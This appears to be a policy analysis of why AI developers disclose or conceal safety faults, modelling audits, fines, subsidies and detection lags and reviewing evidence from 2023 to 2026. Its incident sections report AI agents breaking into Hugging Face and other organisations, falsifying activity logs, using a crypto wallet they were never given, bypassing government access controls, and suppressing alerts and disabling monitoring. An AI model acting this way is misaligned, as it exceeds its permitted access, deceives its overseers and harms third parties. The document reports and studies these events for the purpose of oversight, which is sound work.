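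This result holds only if all detection comes from overseers who audit less when they find little. Leaks, accidents and outside researchers depend much less on what audits found last year. Suppose these sources would expose 30% of concealed faults without any audits. Under the earlier disclosure condition, the detection probability has to reach 40% with the original fine and 29% with the doubled fine. The doubled fine would therefore make every developer disclose, even without audits. Because the condition treats the detection probability as fixed, it is reliable for this kind of detection but misleading when the amount of auditing depends on past findings.

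Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated the argument further in *Crime and Punishment*, and Bianco objected that it should model the two sides as meeting repeatedly instead of once. The objection matters for frontier AI because the same few developers deal with the same overseers for years. Such an overseer may keep auditing even when audits find nothing, because it knows developers will notice if it stops.

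### Fixing the audit rate

Suppose the law requires the overseer to audit 60% of developers each year, chosen at random, whatever it found the year before. A developer that conceals a fault expects to lose 0.6 × 200 = 120, compared with 100 if it discloses. Disclosure spreads until every developer discloses, and it is then evolutionarily stable. The same happens at any fixed rate above 50%, while at a fixed rate below 50% every developer eventually conceals.

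Fines and subsidies regain their usual effect once the audit rate is fixed. Doubling the fine lowers the audit rate needed for full disclosure from 50% to 36%, and a subsidy of 40 lowers it to 30%. An overseer that can audit only 40% of developers could therefore get full disclosure with the doubled fine but not with the original one.

The overseer has to keep its promise to audit even when auditing seems pointless. If every developer discloses, a 60% audit rate costs 2.4 per developer and exposes nothing, whereas audits in the mixed equilibrium cost 2 and bring in 2. The overseer therefore pays a net 2.4 more to raise disclosure by 25 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the public gains more than 9.6 from each fault that a developer discloses instead of concealing. An agency head who looked only at what audits uncovered would still be tempted to cut them. A statutory minimum, a budget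 set for several years and a public lottery to choose which developers to audit would make the promise easier to believe.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* models AI companies that produce true or false content, users who adopt or ignore it, and a government that does or does not regulate. The government never relaxes its regulation, but this results from the values the researchers chose. The companies do not choose whether to disclose faults. The nearest equivalent to false content is a false safety report, so applying the results to disclosure is an inference.

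The researchers ran the model from 64 starting points, with 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each population initially cooperating. Regulating costs the government 9, but it gains 6 and avoids a loss of 5, so it does better to regulate whatever the companies do. It also gains slightly more if companies are truthful and users adopt their content, whereas the overseer in the inspection game gains by exposing wrongdoing. As a result, the three populations settle instead of cycling.

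Where they settle depends on the incentives. True content costs a company 10 to produce. If users adopt its content, a truthful company earns 3 and avoids a reputational loss of 3. Under regulation, it also receives a reward and avoids a penalty. The weak rewards and penalties that failed from every starting point totalled 4 or less, and left the government regulating without effect. The strong ones that succeeded totalled 11 or more, which covers the full cost of true content.

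The starting point would have mattered for incentives of intermediate strength. Suppose the reward and penalty come to 7, a value the researchers did not test. By their equations, when the government regulates, a company then benefits from being truthful only if more than half of users adopt its content, and users benefit from adopting it only if more than half of companies are truthful. If both shares start at 80%, they rise to 100%, and if both start at 20%, they fall to zero. The result that starting points don't matter therefore holds for very weak and very strong incentives, but a real policy's incentives could easily fall between the two.

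*Trust or Check?* also treats regulation as a fixed part of the payoffs, while users and developers adapt to each other. A government can use models of this kind to study what a steady policy would achieve, but not whether its own regulators would stick to that policy.

### When a subsidy ends

Many subsidies are temporary, so an overseer needs to know whether disclosure will outlast the payments. Suppose the audit rate is fixed at 40%, perhaps because the overseer can't afford more. Concealing costs a developer 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average, and disclosing costs 100, so developers conceal. With a subsidy of 40, disclosing costs 60, so disclosure spreads.

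If nothing else has changed when the subsidy ends, disclosure again costs 100 and concealment 80. The share of developers that disclose then falls as fast as it rose, because concealment is now cheaper by 20, the same margin by which disclosure was cheaper under the subsidy. Even if every developer is disclosing when the subsidy ends, a single one trying concealment is enough to start the decline.

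Disclosure can outlast the subsidy if concealment becomes more damaging as it becomes rarer. When few developers disclose, customers may regard a hidden fault as normal. When nearly all of them do, a developer caught hiding one stands out. Suppose the loss of trust $R$ is no longer fixed at 50 and instead rises steadily from 0 when nobody else discloses to 150 when everybody does. An audit rate of 40% and a success rate of 80% give a detection probability of 32%, so the expected cost of concealing is:

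$$0.32 \times (100 + 100 + 150x)$$

Without a subsidy, disclosing costs 100. The two costs are equal when 75% of developers disclose, and this is a tipping point:

| Share disclosing when the subsidy ends | Loss of trust if caught | Expected cost of concealing | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 93 | Disclosure disappears |
| 75% | 112.5 | 100 | Either is possible |
| 90% | 135 | 107 | Every developer discloses |

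The subsidy must be large enough to get disclosure started and must last until disclosure passes the tipping point. A subsidy of 40 makes disclosure worthwhile even for the first developer, which without it would expect to lose only 64 by concealing. A subsidy of 20 works only if at least a third of developers already disclose. Once more than 75% disclose, the overseer can stop paying, so a large, short subsidy may cost less in total than one too small to get disclosure started.

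All this assumes that the reputational incentive to disclose strengthens as more developers disclose, but it could weaken instead. If most developers publish long reports, customers may stop reading them and fail to notice who has published nothing. An overseer would need some evidence that customers notice and punish concealment before relying on that pressure to replace its payments.

A subsidy can also end up lowering disclosure if overseers audit less while it lasts. In the original two-population model, with the loss of trust fixed at 50, a subsidy of 40 lets the equilibrium audit rate drop to 30%. If the subsidy then ends, developers need an audit rate of 50% to keep disclosing. Disclosure falls from 75% to about 12% before auditing recovers enough to stop the decline. An overseer can avoid this by increasing its audits before it ends the payments.

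### How quickly a breach comes to light

Developers may also keep disclosing because a breach would end an arrangement that benefits them, such as lighter supervision or an agreement with rivals. The threat of losing that arrangement weakens if a breach goes unnoticed for a long time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* works out how long detection can take before restraint breaks down, although the two firms in its model choose how fast to develop AI, not whether to disclose. The delay in the model is the deployment lag mentioned earlier, after which each firm automatically sees what its rival has built.

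In the model, safety research advances at a constant speed. Firms face no risk if they keep pace with it, but if either gets ahead, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more when its own capabilities grow and less when its rival's do. Under an agreement to keep pace, each firm holds back as long as it sees its rival doing the same, and races permanently once it sees a breach. Because the rival sees a breach only after a lag, a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead in the meantime, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

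The paper finds that if racing is not very dangerous, no agreement holds, however short the lag, because each firm would rather race even if its rival did too. If racing is dangerous enough, an agreement can hold however long the lag, because a firm would rather hold back even if nobody was watching. At risk levels in between, an agreement can hold only if the lag is below a certain limit.

A numerical example shows how much the lag matters. Let the top development speed be 1 and the speed of safety research 0.5. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capabilities and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that it discounts future profits at a rate of 3. The paper uses these values in one of its own illustrations. For simplicity, let the hazard, or rate of disaster, be a constant $\lambda$ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Relative to current profits, keeping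 to the agreement is worth 0.4, and the paper's formula for a breach that stays hidden for a lag $L$ becomes:

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{1.5+\lambda} - e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}\left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda} - \frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right)$$

As the lag grows, the second term shrinks, so a breach becomes more profitable. The longest lag at which firms still do better to keep the agreement is:

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which an agreement can hold |
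|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, so these figures are more useful for comparing rows than for forecasting in months or years. Firms that face a hazard of 0.9 can tolerate a lag about seven times as long as firms that face 0.6 can. This suggests that fast detection is most valuable when developers believe the danger is real but moderate, which may also be when it is hardest to persuade them to accept it.

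Faster safety research also makes agreements easier to sustain. If the speed of safety research rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a firm that races gains less ground over a rival that keeps pace. The middle range of hazards then runs from 0.25 to 0.5, so a hazard of 0.6 supports an agreement at any detection lag. However, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in the model, so firms that expect each other to race will still race, even when quick detection makes restraint possible.

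The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators, who would shorten the lag. This gives developers a reason to want disclosure from one another, and to accept it themselves in return. A developer planning a breach would want to withdraw first, so the commitment would have to be hard to leave.

The same logic extends, by inference, to a developer's relationship with an overseer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that concealment saves a developer 10 each quarter until the overseer discovers it, after which the developer loses 10 each quarter through closer supervision. If the developer values each quarter at 90% of the one before, concealment is a net loss as long as the overseer discovers it within six quarters. If it values each quarter at only 70% of the one before, perhaps because it expects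 the market to be completely different in a year, the overseer must discover the concealment within one quarter. Developers in a fast-moving industry may therefore need much quicker detection than companies in a stable one.

### A handful of developers

Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated the inspection game with limited numbers of citizens and inspectors, so chance affects the results. At each step, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector play the game and compare their results with those of another randomly chosen pair. If their counterpart in the other pair did better, each copies that counterpart with a probability proportional to the difference.

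When the populations are finite, the cycles do not last. Chance eventually leaves everyone in each population using the same strategy, and nobody can then copy the other one. The size of the penalty now matters, because high penalties make crime more likely to be the strategy that disappears. The example with the doubled fine suggests why, since disclosure rose above 99% in the first swing, and the last concealer among 50 developers would probably have switched to disclosing. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also suppressed it well, and crime was most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. A government that moderately raised a small fine could therefore make concealment more likely, although this finding comes from simulations of only one way of copying.

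When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start, not on the size of the penalty. If crime is too rare for inspections to be worthwhile, inspectors give up and crime takes over. If it is common enough, all inspectors inspect and crime dies out. In the disclosure game, the threshold is 25% of developers concealing information. An industry that starts with 90% of developers disclosing could therefore end with none doing so, because concealment is initially too rare for overseers to keep inspecting.

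These permanent outcomes depend on pure imitation. A developer can think of concealing something without seeing a rival do it, so in practice full disclosure would last a long time but could end when one developer tried concealment. Overseers are also unlikely to form a large group whose members copy the most successful among them. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models one inspector facing a large population of imitators, which is closer to the position of the EU's AI Office, except that the Office oversees only a few companies. A single overseer can decide to keep auditing without waiting for others to do the same. The result about fixed audit rates therefore applies better to small numbers than the smooth cycles do, since it requires only that concealment leaves each developer worse off than disclosure.

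Disclosure above a tipping point is more fragile when there are few developers. In the subsidy example, the tipping point was 75%. If four out of five developers disclose, the share is 80% and rising. If one of the four stops disclosing, the share drops to 60%, and the other three do better to stop too.

### New models and sudden shocks

Progress in AI changes the payoffs. If models become harder to test, audits are less likely to find concealed faults. An audit rate of 60% secures full disclosure when audits find 80% of faults, but not when they find less than two-thirds. If audits find less than 40% of faults, even auditing every developer is not enough. An overseer that fixes its audit rate by law should therefore also set a standard for how well its audits must perform, or let the rate rise when they get worse.

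Developers can also learn to do well on the tests. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, investors and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. The providers decided how to divide their budgets between research, safety and product, but not whether to disclose anything. When the evaluator kept its test questions and their weighting private, the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on ten of 13 benchmarks but grew on three, so secrecy did not reliably make the scores more accurate. The researchers present their results as hypotheses for others to test, not as predictions.

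Disclosure also becomes more expensive as models become more valuable, because each week of delay costs more. In the example where reputation grows with disclosure and audits stay at 40%, full disclosure is stable only while it costs a developer less than about 118. It is stable at a cost of 100, but a 20% increase would make it unstable.

A large but temporary shock can cause a lasting fall in disclosure. Suppose an intense race raises the cost of disclosure from 100 to 150 for a year. Developers start to conceal, since concealment costs them at most 128. If more than 75% still disclose when the cost returns to 100, the share recovers by itself. If fewer do, it keeps falling, and the overseer would have to bring back the subsidy to reverse this. Without a reputation effect, the fall would not outlast the shock, because developers' behaviour would depend only on current costs.

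In one run of the simulation by Dave and colleagues, the leading provider lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month after a critical incident. The regulator commissioned an audit of the provider five months later, and by the end of the run its share had recovered to only about 68%. A single run shows only that this sequence is possible under the model's rules, but it illustrates how a regulator can arrive after customers have reacted, when the developer has little left to lose by disclosing the rest. Dave and colleagues propose using the simulation to study transparency mandates and audits of voluntary safety commitments, but have not yet run those experiments.

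A disclosure practice that lasts may still be the wrong one. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between two AI agents, one that seeks their approval and one that checks its actions for harm. Under certain assumptions about how readily people respond to others' experience, the second agent almost always takes over once its share passes a critical level. The community then cannot go back, even if the agent's idea of harm turns out to differ from the community's. The model does not include disclosure, but a reporting standard could become entrenched in a similar way. If every developer reported the same list of dangerous capabilities and customers rewarded them for it, a developer might gain nothing by reporting a danger that was not on the list. A standard with a fixed date for revision would be easier to correct.

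The small number of developers also makes it hard to tell whether disclosure is lasting. Suppose five developers each have a 75% chance of disclosing in any given year, independently of one another and with unchanging incentives. All five would disclose in about 24% of years, and two or more would conceal something in about 37%. Chance alone could therefore produce a drop that looks like a collapse in disclosure, or a rise that looks like the success of a new law.

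## What have developers disclosed since 2023?

Systematic records of what AI developers disclose go back only to 2023, which is too short to show whether disclosure rises and falls in the cycles that the inspection game predicts. The evidence consists of annual transparency scores, studies of developers' promises and documents, and a series of incidents in 2026. Unlike most of the models, this evidence concerns real choices about disclosure. But it mainly covers what developers told the public, because what they tell overseers in confidence rarely becomes public.

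### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their main AI model, including how they built it and how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare its first three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
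|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, but it asked companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Companies assessed in both years made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. This fits the unravelling argument, since readers of a standard questionnaire can see which answers are missing. But companies had little to lose by giving some of the answers. Several, for example, clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

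In 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

These falls don't all mean that companies became more secretive. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding questions about how companies acquire data and what they know about how their models are used. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14 points. Mistral and Anthropic did not submit reports in 2025, and companies that submit reports tend to score considerably higher. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their falls must have another cause, possibly the new indicators.

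The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though it was one of the three highest scorers. Some companies did disclose less, then, but the 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much less.

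The inspection game can't explain this rise and fall, although the pattern resembles part of an inspection cycle. In that game, disclosure falls because overseers stop checking, but the index researchers checked every time. A simpler explanation is that disclosure put companies at a greater disadvantage as competition increased, or that they saw little benefit from their high scores in 2024. The index's new indicators could also have produced much the same pattern.

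Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored close to one another in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to stand out. If customers treated silence as bad news and disclosure had no downside, the companies with the most favorable information to disclose should have scored well above the others.

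The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, which would fit the models in which a good reputation attracts users. Or these companies may have fewer secrets their rivals want, and so lose less by disclosing. The index doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Capabilities, risks and the means to check them

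Capability results help to sell a model, so developers might be expected to publish more about capabilities than about risks. In 2023, every company in the index was opaque about risks and safeguards, among other topics. By 2025, companies tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but the indicators had changed, so it is hard to say how much the gap had narrowed.

In 2025, companies published evaluation results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the evaluations, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

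This pattern fits the prediction that developers will publish favourable results when outsiders cannot verify them. But developers may also be withholding test questions because publishing them can spoil a test for later use, and because questions about dangerous capabilities may themselves be dangerous.

Readers can learn little about safety from the total score, because the index also covers topics such as a company's water use in training and how it pays data workers. A developer could gain many points without telling an overseer anything new about dangerous capabilities.

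### Promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024.

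The average score was 53%, and companies ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The commitment on information sharing comes closest to disclosure to an overseer. Its four indicators are whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it has a forum or similar mechanism for sharing, and whether that forum covers risks. But public documents are a poor guide to confidential sharing. A company that privately warned a government about a dangerous capability would get no credit if it published nothing about the warning, while a company that announced a partnership might get credit without sharing anything important.

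Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and membership may itself have raised their scores on the information-sharing indicators. Their higher scores therefore do not show that they shared the most useful information.

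The low average fits the commitment model by Han and colleagues, in which some developers make pledges and break them when punishment is weak. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty. However, some companies may have kept their promises without publishing the evidence. This is especially plausible for the security of model weights, since describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some commitments were also a poor fit for certain companies, because not all of the companies develop models. The score therefore measures how well companies documented their compliance, which may differ from how well they complied.

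OpenAI came first in this study but had one of the lowest scores in the 2025 index among the companies that appeared in every edition. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things and the evidence on the commitments ended in 2024. An overseer that rewarded high scores would still favour different companies depending on which study it used.

### Promises that change quietly

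A developer can also weaken a published promise without drawing attention to the change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. The collection includes 43 versions from 12 developers. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, looking for changes in what a developer had committed to do.

For eight of the pairs, the developer had published its own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. The accounts clearly identified 36% of the 392 important changes in these pairs. They gave only a general indication of another 34%, for example by naming the type of commitment but not how it had changed, and did not mention the remaining 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account.

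Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

One change directly affected overseers. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access, but the next version retained only a clause letting the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. OpenAI did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its list of changes. Google DeepMind removed a figure from one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had given a doubling of the earlier rate as an example of substantial acceleration. In its announcement, the company nevertheless described its thresholds as sharper.

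Anthropic has published marked-up versions showing every change for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Its own account of that revision did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 important changes.

Zhu's figures depend on difficult judgements. Zhu was the only human coder, and versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first pass and the checks. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether an account had announced a change clearly or only in part, but matched much more often on whether it had mentioned the change at all.

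The pattern fits selective disclosure, in which developers emphasise good news and count on readers not to look for the rest. But each new framework was public, so a patient reader could have found the changes by comparing the texts. The people who write these accounts may just be more interested in the measures they have added than in those they have dropped. A weaker commitment is also not necessarily worse if the old one was impractical.

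New legal duties have not clearly made developers better at identifying changes to their frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make an important change to a framework. Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three pairs of framework versions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to show that the law made no difference. However, a justification can explain the purpose of a revision without listing what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

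### Models that change after testing

A safety report can also go out of date when the model changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could tell when this had happened. They scored nine AI developers and seven companies that host other developers' models. The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored 23 out of 37, and Meta scored 8.

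Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Eight published a log of changes to their products, but only two of them marked the changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their questions was the one described in the safety report.

Model names can also hide changes. DeepSeek offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months and documented ten releases of the underlying system in that time, but a customer who looked only at the name would not have noticed them. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI used general names for the models it had tested and did not specify the dated version of each one.

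Replicate, one of the hosting companies, already identifies each version of a model by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator that records the code can later check whether the model has changed. Other companies could presumably do something similar, but six of the nine developers have terms of use that restrict, or could be read as restricting, the outside testing that might reveal a change.

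The study measured whether outsiders could detect unannounced changes, not how many occurred. It suggests that the probability of detection in the disclosure condition is low, so a developer with something to hide would have little reason to disclose it. But the same gaps would appear if developers had nothing to hide and customers had never asked for proof. Either way, an overseer that has tested a model can't assume its results still apply a few months later.

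### The incidents of 2026

Incidents are a more direct test because they sometimes show when a developer learned of a problem and when it told others. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

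Several other cases came out in the following months:

| Incident | When it happened | Public account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Outside investigation; California lawsuit |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic on 30 July | No duty to report to California |
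| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | May | Outside researchers and Reuters, then OpenAI | No duty to report to California; OpenAI introduced disclosure rules |
| OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites | June | California's complaint of 16 November | Became part of California's case |

The details of Anthropic's disclosure come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Australian case is an allegation in California's complaint, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

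OpenAI's announcement about the attack on Hugging Face fits the disclosure condition. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret and would have lost more trust by waiting. But OpenAI disclosed its role only a day after tracing the attack to its own agents, as a company that always disclosed such incidents promptly would have done.

What OpenAI knew earlier is less clear. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. They therefore could not determine whether the company had missed or ignored earlier signs.

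The wiki incident is stronger evidence of a decision to stay silent. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI acknowledged its role only after others had made the incident public. The incident, in which agents filled a wiki, also fits poorly into the reporting categories of the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed.

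This is what the disclosure condition predicts when a developer faces no clear duty to report and no fine. OpenAI's explanation was that the industry had no standards for sharing such cases, and it wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how to do so, Gizmodo reported. Both explanations could be true, because a company has a convenient reason to wait if it is unsure whether it must disclose something embarrassing.

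Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta later disclosed incidents too. Once one developer admits that its agents broke into another organisation, people may wonder about the others, which gives developers with less serious incidents a reason to come forward. But the news also gave every developer a reason to search its own records, and the timing would look the same if a company had found an incident that way and reported it immediately.

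### Incidents that developers find late

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a voluntary procedure for reporting others, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a case for review. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer. Many of the cases that outsiders most need to know about will therefore take the longest to publish, though a company may have good reason to wait until a victim has fixed its systems.

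By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI system grading the model's work did not consistently flag this as a problem.

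These cases don't fit the usual assumption that the developer knows about a problem and the overseer does not. A larger fine for concealment could not have made OpenAI report the wallet incident in July, because the company did not yet know about it. A duty to monitor tests and keep records would address that lack of knowledge more directly.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began to publish much more about misbehaving agents. This could be because concealment had become riskier, with victims, journalists and investigators all looking for more incidents. It could also be because OpenAI had started to search more thoroughly and found more to report. The wiki incident supports the first explanation and the wallet incident supports the second, so both probably contributed.

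Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the review to take months.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or very large financial damage, and the break-in appears to have caused none of these.

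The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does not require harm. The agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but they did so during a cybersecurity test, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

A lawyer could argue that this exclusion did not apply, because a test of a model's hacking skills is not necessarily designed to make it falsify its logs. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

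Developers often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than they use in public products, so a dangerous failure may first appear during testing. GovAI recommends that reporting duties cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, since neither California's law nor the EU's rules required one in the Hugging Face case.

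### From disclosure to a lawsuit

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. On 16 November, the office sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

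According to the complaint, the company has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. A month earlier, the company's public list contained 19 incidents. The two lists may count incidents differently, and the public one may have grown since, but the gap suggests that the state knew of many cases that the public did not.

Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. His office said it did not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If this is right, OpenAI disclosed many incidents but gave little detail about them. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with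 the office and will continue to do so.

The lawsuit could make other developers less willing to disclose, since a developer with similar findings might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. Bonta publicly cited the 80 incidents OpenAI had reported to his office. He also pointed to the company's own announcement in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

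It might also reach the opposite conclusion. The state's complaint is about unsafe testing and misleading statements, not OpenAI's disclosure of incidents, and the company's alleged failure to answer questions made its position worse. A government could make this distinction clearer by following the leniency model and promising a lower penalty to developers that report early and in full. GovAI proposes testing such an arrangement.

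The civil penalties alone are unlikely to worry a large developer. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so each would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it might count them differently. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

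### The cases nobody sees

All these patterns come from information that someone eventually disclosed or discovered. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents and discloses 20, and outsiders uncover ten of the other 80. The public would know about only 30 incidents, so the developer would appear to have disclosed two-thirds of its incidents when it had actually disclosed one-fifth.

The bias also affects comparisons between developers. OpenAI accounts for most of the known incidents of 2026, but it has also published a list and begun a very large search of its records. A developer with fewer known incidents may have safer models, monitor them less effectively or be less willing to disclose what it finds.

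Incident counts for recent months are also likely to be too low. OpenAI took months to find many of the incidents from May and June, so it may not yet have found some from August and September. A lower count for those months would therefore not show that its new safeguards had worked.

Official reports will fill only part of the gap. Companies' incident reports to California are confidential, and the state won't publish summaries until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Until then, the public can't tell whether the state has received many reports or none. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

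An overseer could get a better estimate by starting with incidents that outsiders discovered independently and checking how many the developer had already reported. In the invented example, if outsiders were equally likely to find any of the 100 incidents, the developer would already have reported about one in five of those they found. In 2026, outsiders revealed the break-in at Hugging Face and the wiki incident before OpenAI had publicly disclosed either. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, and OpenAI had not yet traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents when outsiders revealed it. The method also misses incidents that stay inside the company, such as agents disabling the systems that monitor them.
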